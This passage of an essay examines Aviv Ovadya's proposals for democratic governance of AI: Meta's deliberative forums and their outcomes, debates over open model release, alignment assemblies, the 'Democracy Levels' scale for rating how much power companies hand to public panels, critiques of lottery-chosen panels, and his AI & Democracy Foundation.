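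Trained facilitators would have been hard to find for that many small groups, so software moderated the discussions. It kept a queue of speakers, gave each up to 45 seconds, prompted people who had stayed quiet and let the group vote to move on. Each group also wrote and ranked questions for a panel of experts. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) cite a randomised trial in Finland that found similar shifts of opinion whether people met in person, met by video with a human moderator, or used this software. They also say they have not managed to reproduce online the camaraderie that forms over coffee and shared meals.

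Participants answered the same questionnaire before and after deliberating. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll* reports these levels of support for measures in members-only spaces. All the measures except the first concern spaces with repeated bullying or harassment.

| Proposal | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Give platform owners access to video from the space | 59 | 71 |
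| Take action against the space's creator | 57 | 67 |
| Make the space less visible to users | 53 | 63 |
| Require the creator to take a course in moderation | 67 | 78 |
| Notify users as they enter | 76 | 85 |
| Stop the creator making money from the space | 49 | 54 |
| Stop the creator inviting more people | 43 | 49 |
| Ban the creator from opening more such spaces | 38 | 45 |
| Remove the space | 39 | 43 |

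The share of factual questions that participants answered correctly also rose by about ten percentage points. The changes of opinion look smaller when averaged. Mean support for video access rose from 6.8 to 7.3 on a scale from 0 to 10.

Every proposal in the table gained support, including those that stayed below 50 per cent. Participants may reasonably have wanted more done about harassment after learning more about it. Spending a weekend considering a list of possible measures might also raise support for them regardless of their merits. Outside advisers vetted the briefing materials, and over 80 per cent of participants called them balanced, but participants can't easily notice an argument that the organisers left out.

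People sometimes change their answers merely because someone asks them twice. Stanford therefore had a control group answer both questionnaires without deliberating, and Goyal and colleagues used it to test whether deliberation did anything more. They looked at whether people changed places relative to each other, using a standard statistic called Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of people who keep their order − pairs who swap) / all pairs

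Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If they move to 4, 5 and 6, they have converged without changing order, and τ is 1. If they move to 5, 4 and 6, the final set of ratings is the same, but one of the three pairs has swapped order, and τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. On 97 per cent of the questions in the 2022 forum, τ was lower among the deliberators than in the control group, which means that the deliberators' ratings changed order more and did not just converge towards the average.

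That does not prove they were reasoning well, since random answers would also lower τ. Transcripts from a 2021 event with American colleges offer a little more evidence. Groups tended to move towards the positions their members voiced, and the association was stronger when speakers justified what they said. Novel arguments had no comparable association. Goyal and colleagues note that these correlations do not establish causes.

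### What Meta did with the results

Before the forum, Harris (2022) wrote in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* that its recommendations would be non-binding, and promised that Meta would respond publicly and explain any actions it took. Ovadya's Facebook example is more demanding, because even in its weaker version the company must explain what it refuses to do.

Meta names one concrete result, "mute assist", a tool that can automatically silence other people's swearing or offer a quick mute button. Meta says the forum played a "direct role" in its decision to add the tool. This is a modest result for a deliberation in 32 countries, and an odd one, because mute assist works in public worlds and the central question was about members-only spaces, although participants answered questions about both.

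In October 2023 Meta held a forum on generative AI with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Broxmeyer's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reports that views shifted by as much as 20.5 per cent on some questions. Most participants came to accept chatbots that seem human, and most thought chatbots should be able to draw on past conversations, in both cases provided that users know. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says the forum influenced the company's approach to chatbot memory, its notices to users, and its decision to give AI agents a more neutral manner by default. Outsiders can't tell which of these choices Meta would have made anyway. Participants had largely endorsed a feature that Meta had commercial reasons to build, so the forum did little to test whether the company would follow an unwelcome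 result.

Later forums were smaller, with 887 people in five countries in 2024 and 503 in two countries in 2025. Ovadya judged the 2022 forum "far from perfect", including in how democratic it was, but a valuable first step.

### From platforms to AI

That verdict comes from *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, Ovadya's October 2023 essay in the Journal of Democracy. By then he was applying the argument to AI, which he thought could do more damage than a social media feed. He describes two bad futures. In "autocratic centralization", a few companies or authoritarian states control extremely powerful AI systems. In "ungovernable decentralization", everyone has such systems, without guardrails, and some people use them to cause massive and irreversible harm. The usual remedy for each makes the other more likely, because breaking up control gives more people dangerous tools, while restricting the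 tools leaves a few organisations in charge of them.

Ovadya proposes to combine "democratic centralization and democratic decentralization". He does not define the phrase closely, but he seems to mean that some powers must stay concentrated and that the public should control whoever holds them. He relies on four innovations. The first is representative deliberation. The second is using AI to support it, through translation, summaries, facilitation and tools such as Polis. The third is "democracy-as-a-service", in which specialist organisations run deliberations for governments and companies, building expertise as they go. One of his examples is the Australian organisation newDemocracy, where he was a research fellow. The fourth is platform democracy, extended to the companies that make AI.

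He wants to use these innovations first to choose the values that AI systems follow. Users can choose some of these values, but every system has defaults, and some limits have to hold whatever the user wants. In 2023 AI companies were mostly setting these defaults and limits alone. Ovadya suggests that companies such as OpenAI and Google, separately or together, could hold a deliberation every quarter and use the results to update their AI "constitutions", the written principles they train models to follow. He says that getting a model to stick to the principles people have chosen would still be a hard technical problem.

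The second use is for global agreements, such as a rule that developers must train AI systems not to help make chemical or biological weapons. The United Nations or another international body could convene a deliberation to find points of agreement, alongside ordinary diplomacy. Ovadya thinks China might take part, because such a deliberation would not directly threaten its leaders if they controlled how it was broadcast at home. But that control would undermine his model, which depends on the public following the deliberation and seeing why its members changed their minds.

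### Open release and catastrophic risk

Ovadya's concern with irreversible harm shapes his view of openly released AI models. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, lets anyone run and alter the model. He grants that this makes research easier and weakens corporate control. But people had already retrained some of the most powerful open models to remove their safeguards, and a company can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. He concludes that one organisation's decision to release a model could irreversibly affect the whole planet.

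The most specific catastrophe Ovadya mentions is an AI-assisted biological attack. He gives no probability for one and does not say that the open models of 2023 could cause one. He reports that some people think the world might need to prohibit the development or open distribution of certain systems. He does not call for a ban himself, but argues that such a divisive question needs a decision process that people broadly trust.

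The asymmetry is real, since a company that waits can still publish later. But a prohibition would have to bind nearly every capable developer, because a single release would defeat it. That is a good reason to want a global agreement, though it also casts doubt on whether one would hold.

In *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, by contrast, Clegg (2023) defended Meta's practice of releasing models and announced the company's forum on chatbots. The forum's guiding questions were about how chatbots should behave, not whether Meta should publish the models behind them, which was the more important decision by Ovadya's argument.

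Companies often describe open release as "democratising" AI. In *Democratising AI*, also from 2023, Elizabeth Seger, Ovadya and colleagues distinguished four meanings of the word: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, spreading the profits, and giving more people a say in how it is governed. These can conflict. Publishing a model's weights helps more people use and develop AI, but if the company alone decides to publish them, the public has no say in a decision that can't be reversed.

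### OpenAI's grants and alignment assemblies

In 2023 OpenAI started a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, which offered ten $100,000 grants to teams to design and test ways for the public to help decide how OpenAI's models behave. Ovadya advised the programme, as he disclosed in his essay. OpenAI said the experiments would not bind its decisions, at least for the time being.

Around the same time, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, popularised the term "alignment assembly" for processes that gather public views on how AI should behave. In one, the project and Anthropic used Polis to let about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Ovadya's quarterly deliberations would be a demanding form of alignment assembly. He supports the general idea but would use a round of online voting only to inform a deliberation, as he would with other collective response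 systems.

He also wanted companies to set money aside in advance for any process that met agreed criteria, so that designers would have a reason to build good ones. He was exploring a fund of his own for such work, so he had a stake in the idea's success.

### Objections to panels chosen by lottery

Some democratic theorists deny that a panel can speak for people who were not on it. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that everyone else would have to defer blindly to the panel's conclusions without having shared in the reasoning. Better deliberation makes the problem worse, because a panel that learns a great deal ends up thinking differently from the public it was chosen to resemble. In a small example from Meta's 2022 forum, participants' support for stopping the creators of abusive spaces from making money rose from 49 to 54 per cent. Support among the billions who had not deliberated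 presumably remained below half.

Ovadya's answer, parascaling, is convincing for a national assembly on abortion that leads the evening news, but less so for a worldwide deliberation on chatbot memory, which few people would watch.

Others doubt that panels resemble the public even at the start. DemocracySpot's *New publication*, which introduces work on the limits of representativeness in citizens' assemblies, calls claims to representativeness "unattainable" and proposes judging assemblies instead by whether they include people and prevent organised minorities from dominating. Ovadya had conceded in 2021 that perfect representation was probably out of reach, but argued that a lottery still does better than many traditional forms of democracy. It surely does better than a chief executive deciding alone.

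Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, make a broader attack and cite Ovadya among its targets. They argue that enthusiasts for lotteries and deliberation imagine disinterested individuals reasoning their way to agreement, and so try to have democracy without politics. Real democracies, they say, depend on lasting parties, movements and associations, whose members have interests, form loyalties, and accept defeat because they expect another chance to win. A panel that meets for a few weekends and disbands gives people none of this. Ovadya's 2021 paper had presented the French climate assembly as a model, but Farrell and Han note that France's deliberative assemblies, the best-known attempt to remedy public discontent this way, appear to have failed.

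Their example of a public that worked is the one that formed around the American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the argument at first, but then had to include patients and donors' families. It took a decade to reach a compromise most of them could accept, and they stayed involved throughout.

Farrell and Han admit that they exaggerate the contrast, and they allow citizens' juries a "subsidiary role". Ovadya's earlier writing partly accommodates their view, since he lets organised interests address the panel and offers deliberation as a complement to diplomacy. He might also say that a decade is too long to wait for rules on a technology that changes every few months. But his answer on power is weaker. The kidney patients could keep pressing until they got a settlement, whereas the 6,000 people in Meta's forum went home after a weekend. If Meta had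 ignored them, they would have had no organisation through which to object.

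## Measuring how democratic decisions about AI are, 2024 to 2026

Meta was free to ignore the 6,000 people in its forum, and the other early corporate trials had the same weakness. A company could choose the question, pay for a careful deliberation and then do what it had already planned. Outsiders had no common way to describe how far this fell short of letting participants make the decision.

Ovadya began by arguing, in *Democracy as Approximation* (2024), that every real democracy only approximates an ideal, and that people disagree about the ideal itself. Some think everyone affected by a decision should have an equal say, while others think those it affects most should have more. A city voting on a new runway, for example, has to decide whether residents under the flight path get extra votes.

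Attention is also scarce, and decision-making systems differ in how much they require and from whom. Elections require a little from every voter and leave the rest of the work to a few representatives, while referendums require a little from everyone on every question. Open consultations require more, but only from people who care enough to take part. Panels chosen by lottery require a great deal from a few dozen or a few hundred people, and nearly everyone else has no part in them. Combining methods can offset these weaknesses. In Oregon, for example, a small panel writes a summary of the arguments for and against a ballot question, and the state sends it to every voter.

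Ovadya needed a scale to measure whether a company's process is more democratic than what the company did before. If no system is fully democratic, that comparison is more useful than asking whether the process meets that standard.

### The Democracy Levels

The scale appears in *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. It measures how much decision-making power passes from a unilateral authority to a democratic system. A unilateral authority is a company, regulator or other body that can decide a matter without anyone else's approval. Ovadya and colleagues modeled the scale on the one engineers use for self-driving cars, on which control passes from the driver to the machine. They illustrate each level with rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people. In the table, the authority is a company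 and the democratic process is a panel.

| Level | What the democratic system does | Example: rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules. |
| L1 | Informs the decision | The panel makes recommendations, and the company turns them into rules as it sees fit. |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The panel writes the rules, which apply as written unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria it set in advance. |
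| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The panel's rules apply as written, unless a procedure agreed in advance finds them infeasible. |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever a set condition arises, such as the planned deployment of a new model. |
| L5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when and how to revise the rules. |

In Ovadya's 2021 example, Mark Zuckerberg promises to carry out any recommendation that receives more than 70 per cent of a panel's vote. That promise would be L3 by these definitions, and it would become L4 if Facebook also had to convene a panel before every election.

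A company can be at different levels for different decisions. It might keep the release of new models at L2 and put the rules it trains them on at L4. It can also limit a commitment, such as by making a decision binding for only two years.

A level describes formal power, which can differ from influence. A company that vetoes every decision at L2 still ranks above one that adopts every recommendation at L1. Levels also don't measure how much a decision matters, so anyone who quotes one needs to say what it covers. Full self-government over a chatbot's greeting would be L5, while a panel's decision on releasing a dangerous model would be L2 if the company could veto it.

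### Why more power can make things worse

Ovadya and colleagues pair the levels with 13 qualities that a democratic system needs before it can safely take on more power. They put these qualities into three groups.

- Process quality concerns the deliberation. Its members should be representative, informed and able to reason together. They should produce a decision that someone can act on, outsiders should be able to follow how they reached it, and the process should withstand manipulation.
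- Delegation concerns the company, which has to commit to the results, fit the process into its work, and make itself technically and legally unable to back out.
- Trust concerns everyone else. The public has to know about the process, be willing to take part and accept the outcome, and watchdogs have to be strong enough to hold the company to its word.

An invented example shows why panels need to make good decisions before those decisions become binding. A company puts ten questions to panels, which return eight good rules and two harmful ones. If the company has a veto, it blocks the two harmful rules and three good ones that would have cost it money, leaving five good rules. Without a veto, all ten take effect. Binding the company is an improvement only if the three extra good rules are worth more than the harm from the two bad ones. If the panels were badly informed and half their rules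 were harmful, the case for a veto would be much stronger. Ovadya and colleagues add that a poor binding decision can cause a backlash that makes the public less willing to trust the next process.

They offer two tools for judging this. The Levels Decision Tool is a list of questions about how much power to hand over. Distrust of the company whatever it decides, disagreement among its staff and high uncertainty are reasons to hand over more, while emergencies and clear existing law are reasons to hand over less. The tool doesn't produce a score, and several answers can be reasons for either. According to the paper, the moral case for giving up power is strongest when the decision affects third parties, they can't reasonably opt out, and the stakes justify the cost. One example is the safety threshold that a powerful model must meet before release.

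The other tool, the Democratic System Card, is a form for describing a process, assessing it on each of the 13 qualities and judging the highest level it could be trusted with. A sample card covers the Habermas Machine, an AI tool that drafts statements a group might jointly endorse and revises them after members criticise them. Ovadya and colleagues say it encourages people to reconsider their first opinions. But it does nothing to inform participants or to make them representative, and participants could misstate their views to shift the result. Another card describes a hypothetical assembly of 100 British citizens who spend 60 hours on AI persuasion. The assembly does well on most qualities but has no power, because the government promises only to reply in public, which is L1 by the paper's definitions.

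### Real cases

The paper rates only a few real cases. The most instructive is Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked around 1,000 Americans for principles for a chatbot's constitution. They sought a sample roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The organisers condensed the results into 75 principles, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023), and compared them with Anthropic's existing 58. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) presents the model trained on the public's constitution as the first language model fine-tuned on collectively gathered principles.

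The model trained on the public's principles was for research, but Anthropic later used one of the principles to train a model that it released. Ovadya and colleagues say the exercise is "arguably" L1, because Anthropic decided how to merge and reword the suggestions, and which to use. It could have been L2 if Anthropic had set the criteria for those decisions in advance, and a binding promise to adopt the result would have made it L3. Even then, the public would have controlled only part of the model. According to *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, such a constitution informs only some of the training, and participants have to take the rest of the development as given.

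Meta's Community Forums are also L1. Its Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews the company's decisions on content, is L4 for its rulings on individual posts, which are regular and bind Meta, but L1 for its advice on broader policy. The Board was not designed to represent the public, so Meta has given more power to a panel of experts than to its most representative bodies. Still, the Board shows that a large technology company can bind itself to outsiders' decisions.

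The L1 rating for Meta's flagship forums isn't generous, even though two of the paper's authors worked at the company.

Companies have continued to consult the public. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to questions on which people's values differ. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's views, because the ranking model had been trained on data about human preferences. OpenAI's staff and an AI model then drafted changes to address the disagreements. After an internal review, OpenAI accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final proposals with the participants.

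OpenAI had a reasonable defence for keeping its veto, because the participants judged single answers and had no reason to consider wider dangers, such as political persuasion aimed at millions of people. A panel with briefings and several weekends could have considered them. In its *Frequently asked questions*, Ovadya's foundation distinguishes deliberation from market research because market research records what people already think. By that standard, OpenAI's exercise was closer to market research.

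In November 2025 Meta, Microsoft and four other companies held a forum with Stanford on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Participants from the United States and India accepted agents for repetitive and low-risk work and wanted safeguards such as final approval over riskier tasks. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls the forum "public consultation". Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans that November and December and plans to repeat the survey. Even with a sample that large, a survey without deliberation could at most inform a decision.

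The most important decisions of 2026 were less democratic. In late September the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on regulating themselves, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate safety tests and incident reporting. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, call the result a national self-governing structure. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that executives and officials settled this in private. The companies say they copied the American financial industry's self-regulator, but a government agency oversees that regulator, and the new body has no such overseer.

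| Case | Level |
|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | L1 |
| Meta's Community Forums on AI | L1 |
| Oversight Board, individual posts | L4, but not representative |
| Oversight Board, policy advice | L1 |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | L1† |
| Industry-wide forum on AI agents, 2025 | L1† |
| White House accord and joint standards body, 2026 | L0† |

*† Ovadya and colleagues did not rate this case. The level applies their definitions to what the sources describe.*

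No example has turned up of an AI company giving a representative deliberation power at L2 or above, though companies may not announce everything they try.

### Objections, and why a company would bind itself

Ovadya and colleagues mostly agree with the libertarian view that people should choose for themselves how they use AI, but they make exceptions for effects on other people and for cases where what people do differs from what they would want on reflection. The first exception is sound. If a chatbot persuades a million voters, people who never used it still live under the government it helped elect. The second is harder to limit, because nearly everyone regrets some of their time on a phone, and a panel could use the exception to justify overruling almost any habit.

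Others think the job belongs to governments alone. The paper replies that companies know more and can move faster, that AI crosses borders, and that politicians may want to entrench their own power. Later events have supported the last point. Austin reports that President Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development, while 63 per cent of Americans in one poll favoured a pause to put safeguards in place. But this also exposes a gap in the proposal. If a panel told a company to slow down and the government made that illegal, the L3 exception for infeasible decisions would apply and the panel's decision would not take effect.

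Accelerationists object that democratic decision-making would hold AI back and help undemocratic rivals. Ovadya and colleagues answer that better methods can make deliberation quick and that good rules may even speed up innovation, but they offer little evidence for the second claim. Standing rules would at least avoid a new deliberation for every model. The public might still choose to go slower. In another poll that Austin cites, 86 per cent of Americans backed independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Choosing to go slower would be a legitimate democratic result, and the paper would be stronger if it said so.

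Defenders of shareholders argue that maximising profit already serves society. The reply is that this is true only if companies pay for the harm they do to others, which usually takes government action, and that public trust is becoming valuable to shareholders anyway. The paper argues that democratic systems cost companies much less than reacting to regulation, a forced break-up or a loss of public trust, but it gives no figures. A company may also get much of the goodwill from a well-publicised L1 forum without giving anything up.

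A company that nobody trusts has one good reason to bind itself. Its promise to listen is worth little because everyone knows it can stop, so a commitment it can't undo is worth more. Executives may also want to be rid of a divisive decision, as Ovadya argued in 2021.

Competition sometimes gives a further reason. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) compare the race between AI companies to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating, but only if nobody deserts. To use invented numbers, suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down. A company that races gains 2 whatever its rival does, and one that slows down alone gains nothing. A company should then slow down if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above two-thirds, and a commitment the rival can't break would be enough to assure it. But if racing past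 a rival that has slowed down is worth 4, racing is always the better choice, and a company that binds itself to slowing down only gives up the lead. Landemore and Tang believe the real race is closer to the first case. They also want the deliberation to be a global citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments, since rivals would not trust a process that one company ran.

The scale itself could still make weak processes look respectable. Claudia Chwalisz, who heads the non-profit DemocracyNext, points out that AI companies still set the agenda and treat the public's input as advice. According to DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, she asked whether deliberations that companies commission about themselves can ever be real oversight, or are "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking". *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*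 (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) makes a similar criticism and argues that outsiders also need the power to challenge decisions, which requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers and independent sources of information. The system card includes questions about accountability, but a company could reach L3 without giving its critics any of these.

The decision tool adds to the worry. It includes a question about whether a democratic process offers an opportunity for less criticism, and it lists favourable treatment from regulators as a possible benefit of acting early. These incentives reward companies for appearing to share power as well as for actually sharing it. The paper also doesn't create an independent body to check the ratings, so a company can fill in its own card.

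Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* takes the more hopeful view that a flawed start can gain legitimacy later, as early democratic constitutions did despite excluding women. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, unlike an L1 forum, those constitutions limited the people in power from the beginning.

The history of the self-driving scale suggests that both sides have a point. The scale didn't stop Tesla from selling a Level 2 system as "Full Self-Driving", but it gave critics a precise way to say what was wrong with the name. An "L1" rating could likewise help critics challenge a company's claim to have democratised its AI, provided the company doesn't rate itself.

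### The AI & Democracy Foundation

Ovadya's own organisation, the AI & Democracy Foundation, maintains the scale. Its legal name is Thoughtful Tech Project Inc, and it is a tax-exempt Californian non-profit. Ovadya is its chief executive and one of four board members, and in spring 2026 its site listed a team of 11, including Luke Thorburn and Kyle Redman. The foundation is in an awkward position because it helps AI companies with democratic pilots and also publishes the standard for judging them.

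The foundation divides its work into strategy, capacity-building and adoption. Its main strategic project, besides the Democracy Levels, is the Democratic Capabilities Gap Map. The map lists the tools, research and products that deliberation still lacks, organised by the qualities on the system card, so that researchers and funders can see what to work on. The foundation's stated goal, reproduced in the Living Library's *The Democratic Capabilities Gap Map*, is that anyone making consequential decisions about AI should have a good enough process available.

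The foundation and DemocracyNext run the Deliberation and Technology Network, which connects people who build deliberative software with those who use and study it. The foundation's *Capacity-building* page also describes a programme that gives organisations and independent researchers access to this software, and small groups in which experienced facilitators share what they know. The foundation mostly leaves it to others to run deliberations.

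The foundation's adoption work is its most ambitious. One project, Case Law for AI, explores whether people could guide AI systems by deciding particular cases, as judges do, instead of writing general principles. The foundation also hopes to help companies make "irrevocable governance commitments" under which certain high-stakes decisions would trigger public participation. Such an arrangement would be L4 if the results of that participation were binding.

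The foundation documents only one funding link, with Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The foundation's *Adoption* page lists two projects under the programme, without giving sums. One develops ways to build democratic accountability into AI companies, and the other uses deliberation to help write formal safety specifications, which are precise statements of what an advanced AI system must and must not do.
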